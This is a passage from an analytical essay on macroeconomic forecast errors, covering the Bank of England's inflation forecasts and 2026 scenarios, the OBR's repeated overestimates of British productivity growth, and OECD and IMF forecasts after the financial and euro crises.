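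This is good evidence that the Bank was not uniquely incompetent, and that a reader in 2021 had no obviously better forecast to use. It is weaker evidence that the Bank's method was sound, because its rivals could have made the same mistake. Staff estimated the two statistical models on data starting in 1997, and inflation mostly stayed near 2 per cent from then until 2021. A model estimated on such data will predict a quick return to 2 per cent, much as COMPASS did by design. Private forecasters may have expected the same because they had lived through the same period.

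Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who work outside the Bank, put part of the blame on slow reactions to errors that were already visible. Showing that other forecasters were also slow does not answer this criticism. Bernanke left room for this view too, writing that if faulty methods did contribute to the misses, central banks in general shared them.

In the third row of the table, the 2025 version of COMPASS did slightly better than the published forecasts at two and three years. This is awkward for the Bank, because its overlays on persistence should have helped most at those horizons. The difference could be chance. Hindsight may also have helped, because staff designed this version after seeing what happened in 2022, even though they fed it only the data available at each date. Another possible advantage is that they estimated it on figures going back to 1987, which include the high inflation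 around 1990 that was missing from the statistical models' data.

### What the Bank changed

| Change | What the Bank did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in COMPASS | Built a fuller treatment of energy into the model it has used since February 2025 | Model change |
| World export prices | Developed a new model to forecast them | Model change to an input, once in use |
| Effect of interest rates | Made it faster in the tools for comparing policies | Model change for those tools, uncertain for the central forecast |
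| Status of the forecast | Replaced the committee's "best collective judgement" with a staff proposal that a majority finds reasonable | Process and wording |
| Supply side of the economy | Reviewed it more often than once a year | Process |
| Error reviews | Began publishing evaluations, with the code and data | Process |
| Scenarios | Published more of them | Cosmetic for the central forecast |
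| Persistent inflation and wage growth | Added an allowance to the models' results | Overlay |

The new version of COMPASS is the most substantial change. Staff have run it on past data without adjusting the results, which makes it possible to distinguish a change in the model from an overlay. But they compared it with the published forecasts rather than with the old version of COMPASS, so the trial does not show how much the new treatment of energy improved the forecasts. The model still needs help with wages, where its one-year errors were nearly twice as large as those in the published forecasts.

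The export price model should help staff predict what foreign exporters will charge, but that addresses only the smaller of the two export price errors. The larger error was about how much of an increase in those prices reaches British shops. The Bank's list of completed changes includes no new standard assumption for this.

The interest-rate change is harder to classify. Staff concluded that the rate rises of 2021–23 had affected output sooner than earlier rises did, with a smaller peak effect. One reason may be that households had built up savings in easy-access accounts during the pandemic, which made their spending more sensitive to rates. Most of the January report presents the faster response as a change to the models used to advise on policy, but a note to one chart describes it as the effect assumed in the Bank's forecast. If staff did put it into the central forecast, it is a model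 change there too.

Changing the status of the forecast moved the Bank partway towards a separate staff forecast, which it declined to produce in 2013. But the committee still has to accept the staff's proposal, and the published number may already reflect what staff expect members to accept, so outsiders have no independent staff forecast to compare with the committee's.

### The persistence overlay

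The Bank's allowance for persistent inflation is the clearest sign of what it still has to fix. From August 2023, the committee said that second-round effects would take longer to fade than they had taken to build up. Members add an amount for these effects to the models' inflation forecast, and staff cross-check its size with the Bernanke–Blanchard model. In the November 2025 forecast, the committee judged that the effects had peaked in 2024 and would disappear by the end of 2027.

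Bank staff report that these judgements made the forecast errors smaller on average, though they do not say by how much. This is plausible, since inflation exceeded the forecast for years and the overlay raised the forecast. It also supports Bernanke's concern. If members must add to the inflation forecast for several years, the equation for inflation probably needs a different parameter, or needs wages and expectations to respond to past prices in a way they currently don't. The Bank has named wages, prices and inflation expectations as priorities for future modelling. Until staff build these mechanisms into the main model, somebody has to remember to add the overlay and to remove it when it is no longer needed.

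### The energy shock of 2026

An energy shock soon tested the Bank's forecasting. In February 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would fall to 2 per cent by spring and stay close to that. Then a conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, and oil rose from $64 a barrel to about $100. In April inflation was 2.8 per cent, and direct energy costs explained nearly all of the difference from the forecast.

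The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* set out three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenario A assumed that energy prices would follow futures markets, that worried households would cut spending unusually sharply, and that there would be no new second-round effects on wages and prices. Scenario B assumed that energy would stay expensive for longer and that second-round effects would be modest. Scenario C assumed a much larger rise in energy prices and strong second-round effects.

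| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, dollars a barrel | 108 | 108 | 130 |
| Peak inflation, per cent | 3.6 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Inflation in mid-2027, per cent | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Inflation in mid-2029, per cent | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Growth in the year to mid-2027, per cent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The scenarios show how far the Bank had built the lessons of 2022 into its models. Staff took the second-round effects in scenario B from the Bernanke–Blanchard model, not COMPASS. For scenario C, they adjusted COMPASS so that people's recent experience of high inflation counted for more. Bernanke had asked for a framework in which long-term inflation expectations can drift away from 2 per cent. Staff used one for scenario C, but as a special adjustment for a severe scenario.

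Outsiders also cannot score the three scenarios afterwards as they would a central forecast, because the Bank gave them no probabilities and did not say which it thought most likely. *Making scenarios add up*, a later paper by Bank staff, addresses part of this problem by applying a statistical method that connects scenarios to a probability distribution. It tries the method retrospectively on A, B and C.

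### Did the scenarios match the Bank's own estimates?

The *Financial Times* questioned whether the Bank's numbers were consistent, according to a summary in Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*. In August 2025 the Bank had published two sets of multipliers, one from its main model and one from a statistical method, which estimate how much a given rise in the oil price changes output and inflation. The newspaper started from the February forecast and applied the multipliers to the April energy prices. This gave higher inflation for Scenario B than the Bank had published. The gap was wider for growth, and one set of multipliers implied a moderate recession by mid-2027.

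The Bank's figures support the point about growth. Scenarios B and C use the same path for interest rates. Oil peaks $22 higher in C and gas peaks at nearly twice the price, but growth in the year to mid-2027 is only 0.3 percentage points lower. Comparing A with B is less informative because the extra weakness in household spending in A offsets the effect of its cheaper energy.

It is harder to say which set of numbers is wrong. The multipliers are three to four times larger than other major central banks' estimates, so they may be wrong and the April scenarios reasonable. The Bank's revised view that energy shocks do less harm to output cannot easily explain the gap, because that view was one reason for rebuilding COMPASS, and the Bank had been using the new version for six months when it published the multipliers. The April report did not mention the multipliers or explain the gap. If the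 main model does imply the larger effects, another model or an overlay must have reduced them, and readers could not tell which.

### Taylor's criticism

Alan Taylor, an economics professor who joined the Monetary Policy Committee in 2024, argued in a June 2026 speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), that the Bank could stop publishing a central forecast but would still need one. Staff build every scenario by changing something in a baseline, so a mistake in the baseline carries over into all of them. He showed the path that the usual procedure would have produced in April, using energy prices from futures markets and the committee's standard judgement about second-round effects. This path lay between scenarios A and B. So the Bank could still produce a central forecast but had chosen not to publish it.

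He objected that households and investors need a view of the most likely path, and that others will supply one if the Bank doesn't. He was not against scenarios, and noted that most of the reaction to April had been positive.

Taylor's second and more basic complaint is about the interest rate path that the Bank takes from financial markets, an issue Bernanke had left for later. The path includes a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty, so it can be higher than the rates people actually expect. Using it in the models makes policy look too tight and pushes forecast inflation below 2 per cent in the second and third years. Publishing a forecast below target would in effect signal to markets that rates should be lower, so, according to Taylor, the committee often needed a sizeable overlay to bring the forecast back up. In recent forecasts the overlay amounted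 to assuming a rise in demand that never came. From February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank's errors were one-sided again, this time with inflation lower and unemployment higher than forecast.

Taylor also thought that the policy implied by the forecasts was too restrictive, and his account of the errors supports that view. But the errors could also have arisen because the committee kept its persistence overlay too large for too long. His argument applies best to 2025. It does not explain the two-year misses after 2021, since staff found that correcting the conditioning assumptions, including interest rates, made little difference to those. He would like the Bank to make a model change, replacing the market path with a model-based one, as Sweden's central bank does.

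Taylor was also frank about the order of the Bank's reforms. Bernanke had advised the Bank to repair its models and software first and to be cautious about changing its communications. By June 2026 it had already changed its charts, its policy statement and its use of scenarios. Taylor praised the staff's work on the models but said it was unfinished. He was still asking for a better treatment of the labour market in COMPASS and a second, more flexible main model.

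### July and November

The Bank seems to have gone back to a central forecast after one quarter without one. The data file accompanying its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) covers "the central projection, as well as projections for the scenarios".

By November energy prices had risen further. In that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026), the committee raised its interest rate from 3.75 to 4 per cent and expected inflation to rise from 3.5 per cent to about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. This forecast was well above Scenario B's 3.2 per cent for the same date and not far below Scenario C's 5.6 per cent. Taylor had described A and B as reasonably central on the information available at the end of April, and C as an extreme case in which energy prices were at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied.

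The change came mostly from energy prices, which the Bank takes as given, so it is weak evidence about the new equations. The committee still saw only limited evidence of effects on other prices and wages, which could mean that these second-round effects are weak or that they are strong but have yet to arrive. Staff expect them to take one to three years to appear, and Taylor found that his scenarios with weak and strong effects hardly differed in the first twelve months. The conflict began about nine months before the November report, so the forecast errors that could show whether the Bank has fixed its persistence problem will not start to arrive until 2027.

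## The Office for Budget Responsibility and British productivity

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic and fiscal forecasts, spent years predicting that growth in productivity, or output per hour worked, would return to 2.2 per cent a year. Nobody controls that rate, whereas the Bank of England can raise interest rates to help bring inflation back to the 2 per cent it forecasts.

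The government set up the OBR in 2010 as an independent body to produce the official forecast, so that people would not suspect ministers of wishful thinking. The OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. Small changes in productivity growth matter because they compound, and because wages, which the government taxes heavily, tend to follow productivity. *Why does lower productivity mean tax rises are more likely?* estimates that cutting forecast productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year would add £14 billion to borrowing in 2029–30, more than the £9.9 billion margin the chancellor had against her borrowing rule in March 2025.

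### Forecasts and outcomes

Until 2016 the OBR assumed that whatever was holding back productivity after the financial crisis would fade within five years, and that growth in output per hour would then return to its pre-crisis average. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report 2017* compared several forecasts with the data.

| Forecast made in | Period | Forecast growth in output per hour, % | Outcome, % |
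|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | End of 2014 to mid-2017 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| March 2016 | End of 2014 to mid-2017 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| March 2017 | Second half of 2016 to first half of 2017 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Over the five years to 2017 output per hour grew by an average of 0.2 per cent a year.

Staff also reviewed the year-ahead forecasts from June 2010 and from every March between 2011 and 2017. Productivity growth fell short of all eight forecasts, while employment growth exceeded all eight and average hours exceeded all but one. These errors largely cancelled out in GDP growth, which was forecast too low four times, too high three times and correctly once, so a check of GDP alone would have found no consistent bias. The errors cancelled out less in the public finances, because growth from extra jobs brings in less tax than growth from higher pay.

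These eight shortfalls are better evidence of a fault than the Bank's run of two-year inflation errors. The OBR made these one-year-ahead forecasts about a year apart, so they overlap little. Eight independent errors would rarely all have the same sign by chance. These errors may not have been independent, since one lasting cause could have lowered productivity every year, but the OBR was assuming that no such cause existed.

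The OBR calls these gaps "differences" and keeps the word "error" for mistakes it could have corrected had it spotted them. That distinction is fair when a war or a pandemic causes the gap, but it is harder to defend for the seventh shortfall in a row, when the forecasters knew about most of the previous six.

### Why the errors kept one sign

The one-equation model of inflation used earlier works for productivity too, with a long-run rate L in place of the 2 and a persistence p, between 0 and 1, in place of the 0.5:

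next year's growth = L + p × (this year's growth − L)

Suppose growth in fact stays at some other rate, g. The error in a forecast made h years ahead is then

error = (1 − p^h) × (g − L)

The first bracket is always positive, so the sign of the error depends only on whether g is above or below L. If L = 2.2, g = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the growth forecast is 1 percentage point too high after one year, 1.5 points after two and 1.9 after five, by which time output per hour is about 8 per cent below the forecast. Raising p to 0.75, so that forecast growth recovers more slowly, halves the one-year error, but the forecast is still too high.

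New data doesn't fix this. Each year forecasters enter the latest disappointing figure, start from a lower point and predict the same climb again. On a chart, each successive forecast bends upwards from a flat line. The OBR treated the crisis as a level shift when it was a trend break. It needed a lower L and was slow to make that change, whereas the Bank of England's inflation models probably needed a higher p.

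| Forecast | Growth assumed by the final year, % | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2015 | 2.2 | Average before the crisis |
| March 2016 | 2.0 | Average of the years before and after the crisis, leaving out 2008 and 2009 |
| November 2016 | 1.8 | Allowance for weaker investment after the Brexit vote |
| November 2017 | 1.2 | Judgement giving more weight to the years since the crisis |

The March 2016 change was a model change, because it replaced a fixed number with a formula. It had little effect because the years before the crisis far outnumbered the years after it, so each new weak year barely moved the average. If the average covered 40 years, for example, one more year at 0.2 per cent would lower it from 2.0 per cent by less than 0.05 percentage points. The November 2016 cut was an overlay on the formula's figure, and the OBR went back to 2.0 per cent for the years beyond the forecast.

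### The reasons for waiting

In the first years after the crisis, the OBR thought firms might be keeping workers they did not need, in which case output per hour would recover once demand did. This was a sensible guess in 2010. But firms with spare workers would have had little reason to hire, and from the start employment grew faster than the OBR had forecast. From mid-2013 unemployment also fell faster than the OBR expected, and by then spare workers could explain little of the weak productivity.

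The OBR then gave considerable weight to damaged banks as an explanation for weak productivity, because they were propping up weak firms and not lending enough to strong ones. By 2017 the banks were much healthier and credit was available, but productivity was still flat. The next hope was that a shortage of workers would push up wages and force firms to use labour better. Unemployment fell to 4.3 per cent, the lowest since the early 1970s, but wages responded little and productivity not at all. The OBR acknowledged that the effect might just be delayed.

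Two explanations for weak productivity remained plausible. Very low interest rates may have kept indebted firms in business, and investment was still weak. Business investment in 2017 was just 5 per cent above its pre-crisis peak, compared with 63 per cent at the same stage after the 1980s recession and 30 per cent after the 1990s recession. But these explanations gave little reason to forecast a recovery, because neither condition was about to end. Investors in September 2017 expected only modest rises in interest rates.

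The OBR said it had assumed that the factors holding back productivity, "whatever they might be", were temporary. I think this explains much of the delay, because the assumption didn't depend on any particular cause, and the OBR could keep it even if every proposed cause was ruled out.

Statisticians also revise productivity data heavily, and the OBR cited past recessions that looked different after later revisions. In March 2017 the data showed output per hour 1.5 per cent higher at the end of 2016 than a year earlier. This looked like the long-awaited recovery, and the OBR kept its 1.8 per cent forecast. Statisticians then cut growth for the 2016 calendar year from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, and productivity fell in the first half of 2017. Because the data was unreliable, the OBR had as much reason to doubt good figures as bad ones. Ordinary revisions were also too small to close the gap that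 had opened by 2017, when output per hour was around 21 per cent below its pre-crisis trend.

The best reason to expect a recovery was the length of the old trend. The Resolution Foundation (2017), a think tank that studies living standards, modelled a scenario in which productivity growth would average only 0.4 per cent a year in the ten years to 2021, lower than in any decade between 1908 and 2015. A forecaster in 2010 therefore had about a century of evidence that slumps like this one do not last. Each weak year made it more likely that the old pattern had stopped, so that evidence counted for less.

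### The November 2017 cut

The OBR announced in its October 2017 evaluation that it would cut its productivity forecast significantly, before it had settled on a number. It based the decision on the whole period since the financial crisis and on similar weakness abroad. It said the reason was not the latest quarters of data or any precise calculation of the effect of Brexit.

In November the figure for the final year fell from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) calls this 0.6-point cut the largest the OBR had made at one time. According to City AM's *Budget 2017* (2017), the cuts to forecast trend growth averaged 0.7 points across the years, so some earlier years must have been cut by more than the final one. The OBR later put the revision at 0.5 points.

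The OBR chose the new figure by judgement. The Resolution Foundation describes the change as a shift towards placing greater weight on post-crisis trends, and no formula fixed how much, so this was an overlay on an input. It still improved the forecast far more than the formula of March 2016, which had changed the forecast for the final year by a third as much. In the year it made this judgement, the OBR also reviewed 19 of the more than 350 models it uses for the public finances, but the three it made a high priority covered corporation tax, self-assessment income tax and a welfare benefit.

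If productivity growth is 0.7 points lower for five years, output per hour ends up roughly 3.5 per cent lower. If hours worked and spending plans stay the same, and the government collects about a third of output in tax, borrowing in the final year is a little over 1 per cent of GDP higher. The OBR expected lower unemployment and a smaller fall in working hours to offset part of this. But its *Overview of the November 2017 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2017) lowered the borrowing forecast for 2017–18 by £8.4 billion, to £49.9 billion, after statisticians had sharply cut their estimate of the previous year's deficit.

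### The pandemic and the 2025 cut

In March 2020 the OBR cut its forecast for the final year by another 0.1 points, citing weak growth and Brexit. The pandemic then made the March forecast useless, and in July the OBR published three scenarios. The central one assumed "scarring" (lasting damage to productivity and employment) and had output regaining its earlier peak by the end of 2022. Output recovered faster. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* of June 2026 concedes that the scarring assumption may have been too pessimistic, though later shocks make it hard to judge. By the end of the five years, GDP was broadly where the central scenario had put it.

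By March 2025 the OBR's medium-term forecast for productivity growth was 1.3 per cent. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the OBR acknowledged that successive forecasts had been too optimistic, and set out one scenario in which the recent weakness lasted and another in which it was entirely cyclical. It did not change its central forecast. City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves* reported that the OBR cited "data volatility" and "temporary factors", much the same reasons as in the previous decade.

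Others also argued for patience that year. *Navigating in the fog*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, noted that the latest data matched the OBR's March forecast and that the Bank of England had just raised its own productivity forecast to within about 0.1 points of the OBR's. Two economists quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* thought it unreasonable to assume that near-stagnation would last forever, partly because AI might raise efficiency.

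In November 2025 the OBR cut the figure to 1.0 per cent. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) gives the averages behind the decision:

| Period | Average growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.6 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.4 |

The whole cut was to total factor productivity growth, the part of productivity growth that extra capital does not explain. The OBR had assumed that this growth would return to halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. Early data after the pandemic seemed to fit that assumption, but later data did not. Output per hour, measured using the official survey of workers, fell by 0.5 per cent a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That survey has known problems, but other measures showed growth no stronger than in the 2010s. The OBR also expected the weakness to last for structural reasons, such as falling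 trade intensity and an ageing population that needs more health and care workers.

It presents the 1.0 per cent as a judgement drawn from all this evidence. The figure is therefore better documented than the 2017 cut, but the halfway assumption had the advantage that an outsider could recalculate it.

Despite the cut to the productivity forecast, expected borrowing in 2029–30 rose by only £6 billion before the effects of new policies, because higher wage growth and inflation would bring in more tax. Revised data also raised the starting level of GDP. As in 2017, other improvements in the same forecast hid much of the cut's effect on borrowing.

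### The allowance for AI

The November 2025 forecast includes a boost to productivity growth from AI that grows with adoption and reaches 0.2 percentage points a year by the end of the five-year forecast. The OBR expects this to be smaller than the boost from computing and communications technology before 2008. Productivity growth reaches 1.5 per cent in its upside scenario, which includes a larger AI effect, and stays at 0.5 per cent in its downside scenario.

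Without AI, the medium-term figure would be about 0.8 per cent, still above the average of either period since the crisis. The forecast therefore still has growth rising from a weak present to a better rate at the end, as the old ones did, but by much less. If growth stays at 0.5 per cent, the formula above gives an eventual error of half a point a year, compared with 2 points when L was 2.2 and growth was 0.2.

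The AI allowance will be hard to check because it reaches full size only around 2030 and, at 0.2 points, is smaller than the 0.3 points that statisticians took off growth in 2016 in a single revision. Productivity growth of 0.8 or 1.2 per cent would be weak evidence of whether the OBR had estimated AI's effect correctly.

### Changes of method by 2026

After the 2022 energy shock, the OBR did change how it models inflation. In March 2022 it had assumed that second-round effects on other prices would add 25 per cent to the direct effect of higher energy prices. It later concluded that the figure was closer to 50 per cent, and the June 2026 report describes a new assumption and new equations for wages and some prices. These changes were easier than fixing the productivity forecast because staff could estimate the numbers involved from a few years of data, and no comparable estimate exists for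 an economy's future long-run growth rate.

The same report calls the 2025 work on total factor productivity a comprehensive review and names business investment, the other driver of productivity, as the next priority. Staff plan to update their models of business investment and use a wider range of models. They are also reviewing how they estimate the productivity lost when energy prices rise. They currently estimate that a lasting 10 per cent rise in fossil fuel prices lowers potential output by 0.13 per cent in the short term and 0.18 per cent in the long term.

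Output per worker then fell short of the forecast again. GDP grew by 1.6 per cent over the two years to 2024–25, against 2.3 per cent in the March 2023 forecast, while employment was higher than forecast. According to Hall-Strutt's (2026) summary of the October 2026 forecast, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, higher energy prices will reduce GDP growth next year. If productivity disappoints again, the OBR will therefore have another plausible temporary cause to which it could attribute the shortfall.

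### Moving earlier, and moving too soon

The OBR's early forecasts contained a deadline, since growth was supposed to return to normal within five years. The June 2010 forecast ended in about 2015, and the OBR first cut its long-run rate in March 2016. On that reading, the OBR waited slightly too long, and its bigger mistake was cutting the rate by only 0.2 points.

The evidence by spring 2015 would have supported a substantial cut to the OBR's productivity forecast, more than two years before it made one. Its last five year-ahead forecasts for productivity had all been too high. That run isn't conclusive, and the count uses figures as they stood in 2017, which differ from what forecasters saw at the time. But firms had also been hiring quickly for two years, which ruled out labour hoarding, the explanation that best justified expecting a rebound.

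Cutting the productivity forecast in 2011 would have been much harder to defend. Productivity usually falls in a recession and then recovers, and two weak years after a banking crisis were not enough evidence that this time was different. A lower forecast would also have pressed the government to raise taxes or cut spending further, when the economy was weak and it was already reducing the deficit quickly. If productivity had then recovered, people would have borne the tax rises or spending cuts unnecessarily. The pandemic scenarios are a mild example of the danger of lowering a forecast too soon, since the OBR allowed for lasting damage immediately and may have allowed for too much.

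Waiting also led governments to base tax and spending plans on revenue from growth that never came, and later chancellors had to find the money. Before the 2025 cut, the Guardian reported that the OBR had for some years been more optimistic about productivity than many other independent forecasters, and it quoted a former Labour adviser who thought the chancellor had "every right to be livid".

The OBR could have limited both risks by moving part of the way. The midpoint between 2.2 per cent and the 0.6 per cent that growth eventually averaged in the 2010s is 1.4 per cent. Using 1.4 for L in the formula above halves the error at every horizon if growth stays at 0.6, and produces an equally large error in the other direction if growth returns to 2.2. A forecaster who could not tell in 2014 which would happen would have had good reason to choose 1.4, and could have raised it again if productivity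 recovered. The OBR could also have written down in 2010 how much output per hour should grow by, say, 2013 if the causes were temporary, and how far it would lower the long-run rate if output per hour grew less than that.

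## The OECD and the IMF after the financial and euro crises

In its May 2008 forecasts, the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries on economic policy, overestimated its members' 2009 growth by more than 5 percentage points on average. Its errors were similarly large after the first oil price shock of the 1970s. *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (Pain, Lewis, Dang and colleagues, 2014) examined the organization's growth and inflation forecasts for 2007–12. Unlike the OBR, which could study only Britain, the OECD had forecasts for dozens of countries caught in the same crisis, so OECD economists could ask what the countries with the largest errors had in common.

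### How the OECD makes a forecast

*The Use of Models in Producing OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Turner, 2016) describes a forecasting process that runs twice a year and takes seven to eight weeks. It starts with central guidance on how the forecasts should move, given new data and changes in things like oil prices and exchange rates. Economists who each follow one or a few countries then write the national forecasts, covering about 60 quarterly variables per country. Colleagues question the forecasts closely, officials from member governments comment, and the economists revise the numbers again.

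The OECD's published forecast is mostly judgement, informed by models. A global model estimates the effects of changes since the last forecast, and the software suggests values for more than half of the variables, but the country economists may ignore the suggestions or use their own equations. Bank of England staff could put the true energy prices into a model and see how much of their inflation error disappeared. The OECD can't do the same with its forecast because no single model produces it, and Turner acknowledges that this makes it harder to separate model errors from wrong assumptions and mistaken judgement.

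### The errors of 2007–12

The size of the errors depended heavily on how far ahead the OECD was looking. The table covers forecasts published each May.

| | Growth in the same year | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average over-prediction, OECD countries, 2007–12 | 0.15 points | 1.5 points |
| Typical error (RMSE), G7 countries, 1991–2006 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Typical error (RMSE), G7 countries, 2007–12 | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
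| Typical error divided by the standard deviation of growth, G7, 2007–12 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

A forecaster who predicted the period's average growth every year would get a ratio of 1 in the last row. Nobody knows that average in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair to the OECD, but a ratio of 1.1 still means that the year-ahead forecasts contained almost no useful information about which years would be good or bad.

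Pain and colleagues found larger forecast errors for countries that traded more and had more foreign banks. The OBR's *External agencies forecast evaluations*, which summarizes the study, also reports larger errors for countries with tight regulation of labour and product markets, and the largest errors where banks had entered the recession with little capital. The OECD concluded that it had underestimated how strongly global shocks spread from one country to another. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one crisis, in which open economies often also had weak banks.

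### What the OECD already knew

The OECD had found most of these weaknesses before the crisis. Vogel (2007), in *How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?*, studied the forecasts for 1991–2006. The same-year forecasts were unbiased, but the year-ahead forecasts were too high on average, mainly because they over-predicted growth in slowdowns. According to Turner's summary, the May forecasts correctly predicted about three quarters of turning points in the same year but only 6 per cent of those a year ahead. A naive rule, such as repeating the last figure or using the average, was on average more accurate than the May forecast for the following year.

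Even earlier, an OECD study of forecasts up to 1998, *A Post‑Mortem on Economic Outlook Projections*, had found that same-year forecasts outperformed year-ahead ones. The crisis therefore made a known weakness much more damaging.

Part of the fault is built into what the OECD publishes. In a 2023 paper, the OECD's chief economist at the time, Clare Lombardelli, in *Lessons from recent OECD experience of macroeconomic forecasting*, explains that its central forecast is the most likely path, given stated assumptions about policy, exchange rates and commodity prices. Suppose growth is 2.5 per cent in nine years out of ten and −3 per cent in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which year will be the bad one. The most likely outcome is always 2.5 per cent, but average growth is

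0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.95 per cent

A forecaster who knows these odds perfectly and publishes the most likely outcome will be 0.55 points too high on average and will miss every recession. This forecaster has a reason to publish the odds as well, but no reason to lower the central forecast.

This explains some of the bias before the crisis, but not all of the bias in 2007–12. If the six years count equally, the 5-point error for 2009 accounts for a little over half of the 1.5-point average. Forecasts for the other five years, several of which were years of recovery, were still too high by an average of up to 0.8 points.

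Another cause was that forecasters usually assumed GDP would converge on potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. The OECD had overestimated potential output in all the major economies just before the crisis, which raised later forecasts, as the OBR's 2.2 per cent figure did.

### The assumption that the euro crisis would ease

From 2010, investors demanded much higher interest rates to lend to several euro area governments. The spread between those rates and Germany's became the usual measure of the crisis. The OECD repeatedly assumed that the crisis would stabilize or ease, and Pain and colleagues found that this assumption was an important source of its forecast errors during the recovery. Growth fell further below forecast in European countries where spreads turned out higher than the OECD had assumed.

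It is fair to treat this as a failed conditioning assumption in a single forecast. Forecasters often have to assume that governments will keep their promises, and predicting that a currency union will break up could itself alarm investors. But the assumption failed in the same direction several times, and each time the OECD made it again. A new plan to end the crisis could always justify another optimistic forecast, much as the OBR's belief in temporary causes did.

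The OECD did publish a downside scenario for the euro area in 2012, warning readers of the danger, but it left its central forecast unchanged. It could simply have assumed that spreads would stay at their current level, without having to predict a break-up.

### Blanchard and Leigh on austerity

Economists at the International Monetary Fund proposed a different explanation for the same errors. Many European governments were cutting spending and raising taxes to reduce their deficits, and forecasters may have underestimated the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output falls for each unit of such austerity. If so, growth would fall furthest short of forecasts where governments planned the most austerity.

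In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested this on 26 European economies. They took the forecasts that the IMF had published in spring 2010 and fitted the line

growth error = a + b × planned austerity

The growth error is actual minus forecast growth over 2010 and 2011. Planned austerity is the improvement in the government's budget balance that the IMF expected over the same two years, as a share of GDP and adjusted for the state of the economy.

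Forecasters already knew the plans, so b should be zero if they allowed for them correctly. If they assumed a multiplier of 0.5 and the true one was m, then b = 0.5 − m. Blanchard and Leigh estimated b at about −1.1, meaning that each extra point of planned austerity went with output about 1.1 points lower than forecast. Informal evidence suggested that IMF forecasters had been using multipliers of about 0.5, which would put the true figure near 1.6. If a government planned cuts worth 3 per cent of GDP, forecasters would have expected them to reduce output by 1.5 per cent, but the actual loss would have been about 4.8 per cent.

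Critics replied that the result depended on a few countries. The *Financial Times* pointed to Greece, which planned severe cuts and saw its economy collapse, and Germany, which planned to loosen its budget and grew faster than expected. On a chart with only 26 points, one point at each extreme can largely determine the slope of the line.

The OECD had a more basic objection. It found little evidence that underestimating the effects of austerity had contributed much to its own forecast errors in the recovery. Countries planning the deepest cuts were often the ones whose borrowing costs later rose most. If the multiplier really was 0.5, but each extra point of planned austerity tended to go with an unexpected credit squeeze that reduced output by 1.1 points, the fitted line would have the same slope. Blanchard and Leigh's result held when they controlled for measures of financial stress at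 the time of the forecast, but stress known in early 2010 is an imperfect guide to what happened in 2011.

The OECD's explanation has a similar weakness. Austerity that shrinks an economy also makes its debt harder to repay, which can push spreads up. Attributing the whole effect of higher spreads to the euro crisis may therefore understate the effect of austerity. Data from two dozen countries over two years are not enough to determine how much the crisis and austerity each contributed.

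The dispute matters less to a forecaster than to a finance minister. Planned cuts predicted growth errors, whether the cause was austerity or the financial trouble that came with it. Once that pattern was visible, forecasters could have lowered their growth forecasts for the countries planning the largest cuts without knowing why it held.

Forecasters may have raised their multipliers. Blanchard and Leigh found a weaker relation between planned fiscal consolidation and growth forecast errors in forecasts made later in the crisis, and suggested that forecasters had partly learned and that multipliers had partly shrunk. Either change would weaken the relation, so we cannot tell from this result how much each contributed. In 2014 IMF staff published a guide to choosing a multiplier for countries without a reliable estimate. A country economist who adopted a larger multiplier as a standing rule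 would be changing the model, while one who just lowered the growth forecast by a point would be adding an overlay, though the published forecast would look the same.

### The IMF's own evaluators

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Fund's board rather than to its management, reviewed the Fund's forecasts in *IMF Forecasts: Process, Quality, and Country Perspectives* (2014). It found that they were about as accurate as private forecasts, but that they over-predicted growth in recessions and crises and were too optimistic in high-profile cases where the Fund was lending a country unusually large sums.

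Matching the accuracy of private forecasters was a low standard, because everyone made nearly the same errors. Turner compared year-ahead forecasts for the G7 by the OECD, the IMF, a British research institute and the average private forecaster from 1991 to 2011. The OECD typically differed from the IMF or the private average by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while average errors ranged from 1.1 points for France to 2.1 for Japan. Only 5 of the 882 pairs of forecasts differed by more than the average error for that country.

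The evaluators suggested that the forecasts clustered partly because an IMF economist who departed from the consensus had to justify it at length in internal reviews, and might prefer to avoid "rocking the boat". Turner adds that both models and people tend to predict a fairly quick return to the old growth rate. The review process may therefore have discouraged the unusual forecasts that a crisis requires. The IMF's lending adds to the pressure against gloomy forecasts, which can make a rescue programme look unworkable before it starts.

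The office recommended that the Fund learn more systematically from its errors, give country economists better guidance on methods, and be more open about its process and past forecasts. Management broadly supported these process changes.

### What the OECD and others changed

| Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| OECD central guidance became more specific and gained weight over country forecasts | Process, with a direct effect on overlays |
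| OECD built indices of financial conditions, including bank lending surveys and credit spreads | Model change to a supporting tool, overlay in the forecast |
| OECD gave more weight to short-term indicator models | Overlay, unless the weight is fixed |
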